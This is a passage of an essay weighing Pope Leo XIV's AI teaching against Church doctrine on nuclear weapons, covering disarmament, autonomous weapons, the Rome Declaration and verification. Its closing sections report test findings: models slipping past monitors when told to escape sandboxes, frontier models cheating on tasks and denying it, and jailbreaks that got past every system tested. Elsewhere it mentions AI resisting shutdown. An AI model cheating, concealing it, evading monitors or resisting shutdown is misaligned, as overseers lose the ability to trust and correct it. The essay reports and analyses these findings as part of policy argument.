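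In §107 he says that alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend, is not enough by itself. That would be true even if alignment succeeded completely, because a surveillance system could do harm by doing exactly what a dictator wants. But people who fear loss of control have a more basic worry, that alignment may fail. They most urgently need to know what a company should do with a powerful system when it cannot tell whether the system is aligned, and saying that alignment is insufficient does not answer that.

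The rule in §198, that people may not leave irreversible decisions to machines, comes shortly after the paragraphs on just war and nuclear deterrence. It applies most obviously to weapons that choose whom to kill. It is harder to apply to the release of an AI system that nobody could recall, because human beings would make that decision. A board of directors that voted to release the system could obey §198 and still do something irreversible.

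These paragraphs supply much of the basis for an argument that AI endangers humanity: people do not understand the systems, they may be building them too fast, good training may not make them safe enough, and some mistakes are permanent. Leo never combines these points into that argument. A Catholic who does can fairly claim to be building on the encyclical, but not that it teaches the conclusion. The 2025 judgement in *Antiqua et Nova* that the danger deserves serious attention still stands, because a pope does not withdraw a point by leaving it out of a weightier document.

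### Leo's statements from September to December 2026

Leo returned to AI several times that autumn. On 24 September he spoke to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, which had advised John Paul II on nuclear war. The official text is *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (Leo XIV, 2026). According to Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo calls for 'responsible and discerning approach' to AI, climate change*, he asked for this approach to both subjects. The comparison with climate change is telling because scientists measure that danger and governments are supposed to manage it over decades, whereas a nuclear war could begin at any moment.

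At a press conference on 28 September, Leo was more direct, saying that fears about AI are not "fake news" but that he was not "in panic mode". A remark to journalists has almost no weight as teaching, but this one is more useful evidence of what Leo thinks than most of his formal texts. It shows that he knew about the fears and did not think them foolish. His calm is also compatible with thinking that the danger is grave.

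The most substantial of these statements was Leo XIV's address on 30 October to AI researchers, at a meeting promoted by the Pontifical Academy for Life. The address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), set out five points. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, attended and reproduced the first point in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026). Leo first says there that the future of AI is "not pre-determined" and depends on human choices. He says people therefore have a duty to guide the technology, change it and sometimes reject its applications. He wanted them to ask what purpose AI should serve as well as what it can do.

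He then said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences "cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled". Silverman reports that he posted the same words on X.

Leo's sentence is closer to Pius XII's control test than any other papal sentence on AI, but it makes a comparison rather than a prohibition. Pius said that nobody may use a weapon whose effects escape human control, while Leo said that a controllable system is better than an uncontrollable one. Someone could agree with Leo and still build the uncontrollable system. Like Pius, Leo was speaking of consequences. A social network that made teenagers miserable in ways its designers never expected would therefore fit his description of an uncontrollable system, even though its owners could easily turn it off.

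A Catholic engineer working on a model that her team does not understand and might not be able to shut down would learn from the October address that she ought to prefer a different project, but not that she must refuse to work on this one. An address to a meeting would in any case be a weak basis for such a serious prohibition, and Leo may well have intended only to state a priority.

Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports that the pope also warned against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, because this could obscure human responsibility. He insisted on human oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. According to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), he told the researchers that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international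 institutions that would put ethical principles into practice.

Leo's priority differs from that of *Antiqua et Nova*, which treated malicious misuse as the most pressing concern. His priority also suits the risk of extinction better. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival, so someone has to be able to make an agreement that covers all of them. But Leo did not give extinction as the reason, and international institutions would be just as useful against fraud or job losses.

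On 2 December Leo XIV received the winners of the Nobel Peace Prize, who were holding their twentieth world summit in Rome. Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates to ensure AI becomes 'an instrument* lists the summit's subjects as nuclear threats, the climate crisis and the risks of AI. In his short address, *Partecipanti al Summit dei Premi Nobel per la Pace*, Leo XIV (2026) said that the laureates could help to keep technological progress from becoming an instrument of division, domination or violence, and quoted his encyclical's description of AI as a valuable aid that calls for attention. Although the setting suited a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, he did not mention nuclear weapons, extinction or loss of control.

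Near the end he hoped that the grandeur of humanity would be "safeguarded for generations to come". He was probably thinking of human dignity rather than human survival, since "the grandeur of humanity" echoes the title of his encyclical.

### Possible reasons for saying so little

The Vatican's own explanation, stated in §102 of the note, is that present harms come first. This fits what Francis chose to write about in 2024. Leo complained in October that people who see AI as a race forget "those who are left behind". A Church with hospitals and schools in the poorest countries has good reason to notice who loses a job or a benefit to a computer.

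This explains why extinction is not the encyclical's main subject, but not why the encyclical omits it entirely. John Paul II wrote about hunger, pollution and the "unimaginable self-destruction" of humanity within a few pages of each other in 1979, when roughly four in ten people lived in extreme poverty, compared with about one in ten now. Leo's encyclical has at least 198 paragraphs, and it could have added one on extinction without neglecting the poor.

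Another possible reason is caution about forecasts. The words "theoretical", "hypothetical" and "unpredictable" appear in *Antiqua et Nova*, and Leo's remark about panic has the same tone. The Vatican had firmer evidence about nuclear weapons, because Hiroshima had already happened and scientists largely agreed about what a nuclear war would do to people and cities. AI researchers have no such agreement, so a pope who gave a figure for the risk would be taking sides in a technical dispute. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Half of those who answered put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5 per cent or less, but a large minority put it at 10 per cent or more.

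Leo would not need a figure to warn of the danger. In Hiroshima, John Paul II asked whether the destruction of humanity was "a real possibility" without estimating the odds. A five per cent risk would be appalling in almost any other setting, since nobody would board an aircraft with a one in twenty chance of crashing. Uncertainty about the odds is a good reason for Leo to avoid predictions, but he could have said, as the note did, that the danger deserves serious attention.

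A third explanation, and the one best supported by Leo's own words, is that he distrusts stories in which technology has a destiny of its own. He began his October address by denying that AI's future is fixed, and he objected to legal personhood for AI because it would hide the people responsible. The Vatican offices had expressed the same view in §111, quoting the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it unworthy to transfer responsibility "from man to a machine". Some people in the industry talk about superintelligence as if it were coming whatever anyone decides. If Leo hears predictions of extinction as a pessimistic version of that story, he may think repeating them would encourage people to give up.

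But most people who warn about extinction say it can be avoided. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, does not think catastrophe is inevitable, and in March 2023 his organisation called on laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. The request makes sense only if people can choose, and it resembles Leo's own paragraph about a slower pace. John Paul II said both that humanity might destroy itself and that it was not destined to. Leo's distrust of fatalism therefore probably explains his tone and emphasis, but it gives him no reason to avoid the subject.

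A less charitable reading is that the Vatican is avoiding the subject. The Pontifical Academy for Life launched an ethical charter for AI in 2020 with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories, and it might not want to accuse its partners of endangering everyone. Vatican officials may also fear looking ridiculous if the danger turns out to be imaginary. The texts offer some support for this reading. In the note, the paragraph on existential risk is followed immediately by one that calls the risk theoretical, and Leo did not compare nuclear weapons and AI at the Nobel summit, although both were on the programme.

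Leo's own statements are further evidence that he is not trying to please technology companies. He has suggested that they slow down, told them that alignment is not enough, and said in public that the fears are not fake news. Tegmark, who would have reason to complain if he thought the Vatican was evading the question, praised its "strong moral leadership", according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*. His praise is not conclusive, because campaigners are usually generous to powerful allies. Marcus, who has long argued that the industry exaggerates what its systems can do, called Leo "by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders". Leo has not said whether AI could kill everyone, which makes it easier for both men to admire him.

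No known document shows that anyone in the Vatican decided to keep quiet about AI catastrophe, and caution and a dislike of prophecies about technology are enough to explain most of what Leo has and has not said. The charge that he is avoiding the subject would be much stronger if the Pontifical Academy of Sciences told him the danger was real, as it told John Paul II about nuclear war in 1981, and he still did not mention it.

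## What Leo XIV means by disarming AI

Leo has said little about extinction but a good deal about who holds power over AI, and his term for the remedy, disarmament, comes from the Church's nuclear teaching. In his speech of 25 May 2026, in the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he said that AI "needs to be disarmed". He admitted that the word was strong and said he chose it to attract attention. He recalled the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament, then said that AI must "in a similar sense" be freed from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death".

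The phrase "in a similar sense" is vague, because most AI is not a weapon. The only speaker Leo thanked by name was Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes to build frontier AI. Leo would be unlikely to involve an AI developer if he wanted to abolish AI, so he evidently expects it to continue in some form. Later in the speech he told his listeners not to fear AI. He said that disarming was not enough and that people also had to build, as he had seen them do after the 2017 floods in Peru, where he was a missionary.

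### Four meanings of "disarm"

In §110 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, disarming AI includes no longer using it to compete for military, commercial or political dominance. It also means rejecting the idea that having the most powerful technology gives anyone a right to rule, preventing any small group from holding a monopoly over AI, and opening decisions about it to public debate.

Nuclear disarmament involves getting rid of weapons. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the middle of 1991, and each sent inspectors to watch the other do it. Leo's four meanings of disarming AI all concern how people treat one another, so a company could disarm in his sense and still keep all its chips and models.

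Ending the race for dominance is the closest of the four to the nuclear teaching. AI companies are in much the same trap that the Second Vatican Council saw in the arms race. If two companies each cut a month of safety testing for fear that the other will release first, both release less-tested models and neither gains a lead. But unlike missiles, which governments hoped never to use, AI models are sold to people who want them now, so slowing down immediately costs the companies money and may delay a useful medicine.

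The claim that power gives no right to rule is also relevant to the history of nuclear weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers also hold the permanent seats and vetoes on the UN Security Council. They owe the seats to the outcome of the Second World War, when only one of them had the bomb, but the overlap encourages other governments to think that nuclear weapons bring status. With AI, the claim applies to companies too. A firm whose software collects taxes more efficiently than any civil servant may sell it to the government, but that gives the firm no say in what the taxes should be.

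The nuclear comparison fails on monopoly. Governments have spent more than fifty years trying to keep the number of nuclear states small, while breaking a monopoly normally means having more owners. Breaking a monopoly also conflicts with ending the race. If a regulator split the leading AI company into three, it would weaken the monopoly but add two competitors. A race that ended because one company pulled far ahead would leave that company with a complete monopoly.

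Shared public control could meet both demands. In 1946 the United States proposed handing its atomic monopoly to an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear work worldwide, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Leo has not proposed anything so ambitious; in the May speech he said only that every great technical power needs "moral discernment and public control".

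The nuclear age began with little public debate. A handful of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb, and Parliament learned of it more than a year later. Leo wants the people affected by AI to have a say before similar decisions are made about it. This does not require companies to publish everything. For example, citizens do not need to see virus designs to debate whether anyone should build a system that can produce them.

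People could still lose control of an AI system even if all four demands were met. For example, a single public project with no rivals, an elected board and plenty of public debate could train a system that copies itself and resists shutdown. Disarming AI helps prevent loss of control only indirectly, by giving engineers more time and fewer reasons to take risks.

### Nuclear weapons and nuclear energy

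Immediately after comparing AI with nuclear arms, Leo said that AI, "like nuclear energy", must serve everyone and the common good. This second comparison points to a different policy. The Church wants governments to abolish nuclear weapons, but it has never asked them to give up reactors or radiation treatment for cancer. It wants them to share these benefits and keep nuclear technology out of weapons.

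The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the Holy See helped to found in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and inspects reactors and fuel plants to check that nobody is diverting material to bombs. In a statement on the prohibition treaty, the Holy See praised the agency's verification work and asked all states to renounce nuclear energy "for warfare", a request that did not extend to power stations.

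Vatican diplomats have followed the energy model since at least 2021, when they proposed an international organisation for AI. The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023) reported that Archbishop Gallagher told the General Assembly he favoured a body to help countries exchange technology "for peaceful uses".

A government that took the weapons comparison literally would stop building frontier AI and dismantle what exists, while one that followed the energy comparison would license it, inspect it and help poorer countries use it. The energy comparison fits Leo's speech better, since he asked people to build, and it also fits his objection to monopoly.

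But sharing nuclear technology also helped India build a bomb. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Inspectors can at least look for a physical difference, because power stations usually run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent and bombs need about 90. AI has no such dividing line, because the same model might help a chemist design a medicine or a poison. Sharing the benefits of AI widely therefore also shares the danger.

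### Autonomous weapons

The nuclear teaching transfers most directly to autonomous weapons, because these are actual weapons and a treaty can ban them. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* defines them as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". This definition covers a gun that fires by itself at anyone who crosses a line, but not a drone whose pilot chooses the target and fires the missile.

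*Magnifica Humanitas* deals with AI in war in §§197–200. In §198 Leo rules out leaving irreversible decisions to machines, and in §200 he also requires human control. According to Silverman, Leo specified in his October address that human oversight must be "effective, informed, and responsible", criteria that an army can fail separately.

Oversight is effective only if the person can still stop the attack, and an operator with two seconds to press a veto button usually cannot. It is informed only if that person knows what the machine is about to hit and why. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that some Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds checking each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender. The army replied that its analysts had to examine targets independently. If the report is right, a person approved every strike but had little control over it. Oversight is responsible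 only if somebody answers for the result, so when a drone kills a wedding party, it is not enough for the commander to blame the programmer and the programmer to blame the data.

Balthasar (2026), in *Why ‘human control’ over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds*, argues that oversight has to cover a weapon's whole life, not just the moment of attack. That seems right, because if engineers trained a drone on too few pictures of farmers carrying tools, no officer can fix the mistake in the seconds before it fires. But spreading oversight over years and hundreds of people makes it harder to identify who should answer for a death, so meeting the first two criteria can make the third harder to meet.

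The Holy See took a proposal on lethal autonomous weapons to Geneva in November 2026. According to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it asked for a moratorium on developing and using these weapons, and a ban on those that target human beings or "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) adds that a binding treaty would regulate the rest. Vatican diplomats also revived their 2021 idea of an international AI organisation.

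Under this proposal, a warship far from land could probably still use an automatic gun to shoot down incoming missiles, but an army could not send a drone into a valley to kill whoever is carrying a rifle. A missile that hunts for tanks by itself is harder to classify, because its target is a machine that usually has three or four people inside.

The ban on weapons likely to cause accidental deaths is stricter than the principle of double effect, which sometimes permits a pilot to cause such deaths. The Holy See does not extend this permission to machines, because someone has to weigh the reason for an attack against the deaths. InfoVaticana reports that the Holy See's diplomats think this weighing requires human virtues that no machine can exercise.

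The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that a machine might obey the laws of war better than a frightened soldier, since it does not panic or want revenge. If autonomous weapons halved the number of civilian deaths, a ban would mean more civilians died, and their families would take little comfort in knowing that a person with the right virtues had made the decision. The Vatican can still answer that nobody should be killed unless another human being has judged it justified, but it should admit that more people may die as a result.

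Its other argument is stronger and closer to that of Pius XII. According to Catholic Culture, the Holy See warned that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and set off a "rapid and uncontrollable escalation". Something similar happened in finance on 6 May 2010, when the main American share index fell by about 600 points in five minutes, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. The index recovered most of the loss within half an hour, but deaths in a battle that started this way could not be reversed.

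Pius XII's 1954 control test does not easily cover a war that escalates through human orders. Two autonomous forces could escalate a war without human orders, so in this respect the test fits AI better than it fits some nuclear weapons.

### What the states decided in Geneva

The Holy See had supported the UN Secretary-General's call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. On 30 October Leo urged the governments about to meet in Geneva to take "concrete measures" to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as ABC Color's *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas* (2026) translates his words.

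They did not do so. The conference was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on a binding text, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported the idea or were open to it. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia thought the existing laws of war were sufficient. On 21 November the states gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and the states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

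The Swiss presidency called this a significant step forward, but the Red Cross regretted it. Max Tegmark, who praised Leo's leadership on AI, complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states had agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year".

The result is better than nothing, because the experts now have a deadline and a text to produce. But the states accepted no interim limit on the weapons, which is what the Holy See wanted a moratorium to provide. In 1983 the American bishops had asked that deterrence be a step toward disarmament. By that standard, two more years of drafting will count as progress only if armies do not deploy the weapons everywhere in that time.

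The 98 states could also negotiate without the others. After the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty, which they signed in Ottawa the next year. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of it, as they have of the nuclear prohibition treaty. Such a treaty can make a weapon disreputable, and the mine treaty led to the destruction of tens of millions of mines, but a treaty without the great powers would not stop them from fighting each other with autonomous weapons.

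### The Rome Declaration

In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates and other experts went much further than Leo on frontier AI. According to CADE Project's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI*, more than 200 people attended their three-day assembly, and the Vatican hosted the first two days. They met at Castel Gandolfo, where Pius XII had set out his control test to an audience of doctors in 1954. Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) names International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War as one of the meeting's two organisers. The other had organised a smaller assembly in Chicago the year before, which issued *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025).

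Participants signed the new text, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), at Rome's city hall on 16 July. It is usually called the Rome Declaration. It is not Church teaching, because neither the pope nor a body of bishops issued it, and hosting a meeting does not make its conclusions official. The published copy misspells the encyclical's title, so a Vatican office probably did not edit it. *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration* (Taboada and Torres Fonseca, 2026) quotes a Vatican official who welcomed the text, Andrea Ciucci, chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life. He linked it to the encyclical and called it particularly important because laureates had signed it.

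| What the signatories ask for | Closest passage in *Magnifica Humanitas* | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Disarm "the next arms race, both AI and nuclear" | §110, on disarming AI | Very little |
| Developers publish the principles that guide their models and are liable if the models break them | §107, alignment is not enough | The signatories add legal liability |
| A coordinated slowdown of frontier AI, with verification and evaluations | §106, a slower pace may be right | Leo permits what the signatories request |
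| No fully automated self-improvement without means to monitor and halt it | §98, the inner workings of AI are largely unknown | Leo describes a problem and the signatories set a limit |
| No automated system makes the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon | §198, no irreversible decisions left to machines | Leo's rule covers far more than nuclear weapons |
| A treaty against "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear command | §200, human control | The signatories want a specific treaty |
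| Elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed time | §194, deterrence is not indispensable | The signatories want a timetable |

The signatories asked governments and companies to "enable" a slowdown by setting up shared mechanisms, not to slow down now. This is a practical request, since no company will slow down on a promise it cannot check. But a government could spend ten years designing the mechanisms without slowing anything.

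Self-improvement here means that an AI system designs a more capable successor, which designs another, and so on. Engineers might then have to understand systems built by other AI systems, at a pace people did not set. The signatories' limit recalls Pius XII's 1943 worry about a runaway chain reaction. It is also the part of the declaration that bears most directly on loss of control, because it applies before anyone has caused harm.

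It has two gaps. First, a company could keep one employee to approve each step and say that the process was not "fully automated". Second, the signatories did not say who decides whether the means of halting a system would work. This matters because a capable system might behave well in the test and resist later. An outside inspector would be a better judge than the company that wants to proceed.

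*Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026), a report in the magazine *Arms Control Today*, opens with the proposed treaty on nuclear command. The word "reckless" will cause trouble, because every government thinks its own plans are prudent. Software that sorts satellite images for a human analyst might be acceptable under such a treaty, or it might cause the next false alarm. The signatories addressed part of this danger by also asking nuclear states to lower alert levels and give leaders more time to decide.

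In its last line the declaration describes human survival and the survival of future generations as "at stake". The encyclical has no equivalent.

### The fear of a world government

Some people think that this kind of cooperation is more dangerous than AI. Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the defence software company Palantir, made the case in four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025. The lectures were private, but newspapers obtained recordings. His argument runs roughly like this:

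1. People are increasingly afraid of catastrophes such as nuclear war, climate change and runaway AI.
2. Only a power above all states could reliably prevent them.
3. Frightened people will therefore accept a world government that promises safety and holds back science.
4. Nobody could escape or remove such a government, so it would be a permanent tyranny.

Thiel accepts that technology could destroy humanity, but he thinks people see this danger clearly and overlook the other danger. He has often cited St Paul's warning, in 1 Thessalonians 5:3, that destruction will come when people talk of peace and security. In his May speech, Leo quoted verse 6 of the same chapter, in which Paul tells his readers to stay awake.

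Catholics have reasons to take the objection seriously. The Catechism teaches that a final deception will offer people an apparent solution to their problems in exchange for abandoning the truth. In *Lord of the World*, a 1907 novel by the English priest Robert Hugh Benson that Francis recommended to reporters, a charming politician ends the threat of world war and becomes a tyrant whom almost everyone adores. A permanent world tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe, so Thiel is comparing two existential risks.

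The Catholic reply rests on subsidiarity, which also limited the worldwide authority that John XXIII proposed in *Pacem in Terris*. Pius XI stated the principle in 1931, calling it an injustice for a higher body to take over what a smaller one can do. Catholic Outlook notes that the Vatican applied subsidiarity to AI before the encyclical, asking for regulatory decisions to be made at several levels of society. A school can decide whether its pupils may use a chatbot for homework, and a national government can set rules for AI in its hospitals. Neither can make a foreign company test a system whose failure would harm everyone, so that task belongs to an international body.

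Leo's idea of disarming AI counts against a tyranny of this kind. If technical power gives nobody a right to rule, an international agency that controlled the best AI would have no more right to rule than a company that did.

Existing agencies are also much weaker than the government Thiel fears. The IAEA has inspectors but no army. North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Such an agency is too weak to be tyrannical, but it may also be unable to stop a determined state.

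Subsidiarity also has to be enforced. People can use it to decide which powers to hand to a higher authority, but that authority might not give them back. The danger would grow if powerful AI became cheap. Inspectors can watch a few hundred large data centres without troubling ordinary people. If anyone could build a dangerous system on a home computer, preventing this might require watching everyone, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2019 about destructive technologies in general.

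But an unregulated AI race could also produce a world government. A company or state that developed much more capable AI before its rivals might be able to dominate them all, without the consent or legal limits that Catholic teaching demands. Thiel's argument supports giving an international body narrow powers and letting its members leave or dissolve it, but it does not show that having no such body is safer.

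### Whether anyone could check

Even a body with narrow powers has to know whether its members are keeping their promises. The Holy See called strong verification "of paramount importance" for nuclear disarmament, but many arms-control specialists doubt that it is possible for AI. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth identified two main obstacles in a 2022 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. AI is useful for almost everything, so few states want to give it up, and it is mostly software, which outsiders can hardly inspect without learning secrets.

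Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year and count the warheads on a missile they chose. An inspector could not tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for a pilot's order or picks its own targets, and its owner could change how it works with a software update after the inspection. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore depend heavily on records, tests and investigation after an attack.

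Frontier AI is easier to monitor in one respect, because training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed that these chips save occasional snapshots of the model during training, so that inspectors could later check how its owner had trained it. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer chips, so any threshold based on the number of chips would need regular revision. Unlike a missile, a trained model can also be copied onto a few disks.

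Without verification, a state can sign a treaty and secretly break it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, in 1972 and then ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Compliance is hard to verify in biology, as in AI, because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons.

Nuclear verification was also poor at first. In 1963, the year of *Pacem in Terris*, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a complete test ban because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would allow three at most. They banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater instead, since each could detect those from outside the other's territory. They did not accept regular inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987. Governments could likewise start by limiting the largest AI training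 runs, which they can already detect, while engineers work on ways to check the rest.

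## Whether the nuclear judgement applies to advanced AI

Governments could probably limit the largest AI training runs, but they would first need a reason to do it. The Church's teaching on nuclear weapons may supply one. Leo XIV compared AI with nuclear weapons in a speech and did not argue for the comparison, so a Catholic who wants to rely on it has to supply the argument. It would run roughly like this:

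1. The Church judged nuclear weapons by certain features: indiscriminate effects that escape human control, a standing risk of accident, a race that no government can easily leave alone, and the lack of any authority able to stop it.
2. Those features justified the judgement, whether or not the thing that has them is a weapon.
3. Some advanced AI has these features, or may have them.
4. Things that share the features behind a judgement deserve the same judgement.
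5. Therefore some advanced AI deserves the judgement that the Church passed on nuclear weapons.

### What the Church judged by

The history in the opening premise is accurate, but the features supported different conclusions. Pius XII ruled out the use of some weapons because their effects could not be controlled. Francis cited the risk of accident when he condemned the possession of nuclear weapons. The Second Vatican Council called the arms race a trap but did not tell any one government to leave it.

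The Council upheld armed governments' right of defence partly because there was no international authority. An AI company accused of racing could use the same gap as an excuse, saying it has to keep up with its rivals because nobody can stop them.

Scholars also disagree about whether Francis changed Church teaching on nuclear deterrence in 2017. In *Papal Condemnation of Nuclear Deterrence and What Is Next* (2018), Gerard Powers, who coordinates the Catholic Peacebuilding Network, argues that Francis kept John Paul II's test for deterrence and found that governments were failing it. Powers points out that Archbishop Celestino Migliore, a Vatican diplomat, had reached much the same verdict in 2010, when he said that the Cold War conditions behind the Church's "limited toleration" of deterrence no longer applied. *Francis and the Bomb*, an essay on the ethics of deterrence, holds instead that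 Francis broke with the Church's established position.

If Francis laid down a new principle, a Catholic could try to apply it directly to AI and say that nobody may possess something this dangerous. On Powers's reading, the precedent instead offers a way of judging, which is to set conditions, check the facts, and withdraw permission if the conditions aren't met. His reading fits Francis's speeches better, but it makes the argument from precedent harder because someone has to check the facts again for AI.

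### Whether the intention to kill mattered most

The strictest critics of deterrence, Finnis, Boyle and Grisez, hardly relied on the features in the argument, because they objected to its conditional intention to kill innocent people. Powers also lists this intention among the Holy See's long-standing concerns. AI developers have no such intention. A company that trains a model to write software does not plan to kill anyone if a rival misbehaves, so the most severe argument against nuclear weapons does not apply to it.

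But the control test and Francis's argument from accidents do not depend on intention. Fallout spreads regardless of what a general intends, and a missile launched by mistake still kills people.

The negotiations on the prohibition treaty also suggest that the Holy See judged nuclear weapons more by their features than by their category. According to Powers, it proposed deleting the word "any" from the language on the consequences and legality of using nuclear weapons, because the weapons and their possible uses vary. Its diplomats would have had no reason to propose this if a weapon's being nuclear were enough to settle the matter.

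Nuclear power stations are a harder test. The Church has never condemned them, even though they can have accidents and fallout from Chernobyl crossed much of Europe in 1986. The scale of the possible harm is a more likely explanation than the fact that power stations are not weapons, though an opponent could argue otherwise. The Chernobyl accident drove about 350,000 people from their homes and may eventually kill several thousand through cancer, but no reactor accident could end civilization. The second premise should therefore say that a risk of accident justifies a condemnation like Francis's only if the accident could be catastrophic on a very large scale.

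Biology has a closer parallel to AI. In 2011 two teams of scientists who wanted to learn how a pandemic might begin altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Nobody thought they meant to kill anyone, but their good intentions did not establish that the work was safe, and a leak could have been disastrous. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to suspend such work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year.

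A judgement on AI that rests on the control test and the risk of accident, rather than on intention, would allow exceptions, and new facts could overturn it. Good results cannot justify an intention to murder, but a risk can be reasonable or unreasonable depending on how large it is, what it is for, and whether there is a safer way.

### Whether AI has the features

The race is the easiest feature to establish. In July 2026 the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly described an "equally dangerous AI race" beginning alongside the nuclear one. AI expert Miles Brundage told the assembly that speed and competition make loss of human control much more likely, according to a participant in a Council on Foreign Relations webinar that month, *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI*.

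The lack of a higher authority applies only partly to AI. No international body can stop a developer, but a company, unlike the Soviet Union, is subject to a government. The American and Chinese governments could halt most frontier training at home, but no authority exists that could assure each of them that the other had stopped.

The main question is whether the effects of AI could escape human control, and one Vatican body has come close to saying that they could. Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster* quotes the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the pope's doctrinal office, as saying that artificial general intelligence "could have profound consequences that risk escaping human control". The wording is strikingly like Pius XII's, but the commission was describing what may happen where people consciously weaken or abandon parts of their own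 intelligence. That sounds more like dependence than like a system that resists shutdown. Compact also treats the document as part of the Magisterium, but it isn't, because the commission is only advisory.

### The evidence in late 2026

The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, tests frontier models before their release. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), developers cannot yet guarantee that these systems will behave as intended. Recent incidents, including one during the institute's own tests, have shown that they sometimes do not.

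The usual safeguard is a monitor, typically a second AI system that reviews the first one's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. A monitor can block a dangerous step only if it detects the step in advance. The institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they are better able to control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When its researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older ones did. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, states that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than the researchers had anticipated.

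The models in the sandbox test were following instructions, so the result shows what they can do, not what they would do unprompted. Other tests provide some evidence about unprompted behaviour. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models cheated when the institute gave them cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

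People inside the companies are worried too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between AI's power and human control over it. These people know the systems better than anyone else, but outsiders cannot check anonymous accounts of unreleased models.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 6 December 2026) reports a finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If cheating in small matters is a warning about large ones, this should be reassuring. It is less reassuring because monitoring became harder over the same period, and tests only count the cheating that somebody detects.

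Safeguards against misuse have improved as well. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* covered universal jailbreaks, general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. The time the institute's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, though they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. The report is about a year old. It mostly concerns malicious users, whom the Vatican ranked as the more pressing danger in 2025, and contains little about systems that resist their makers.

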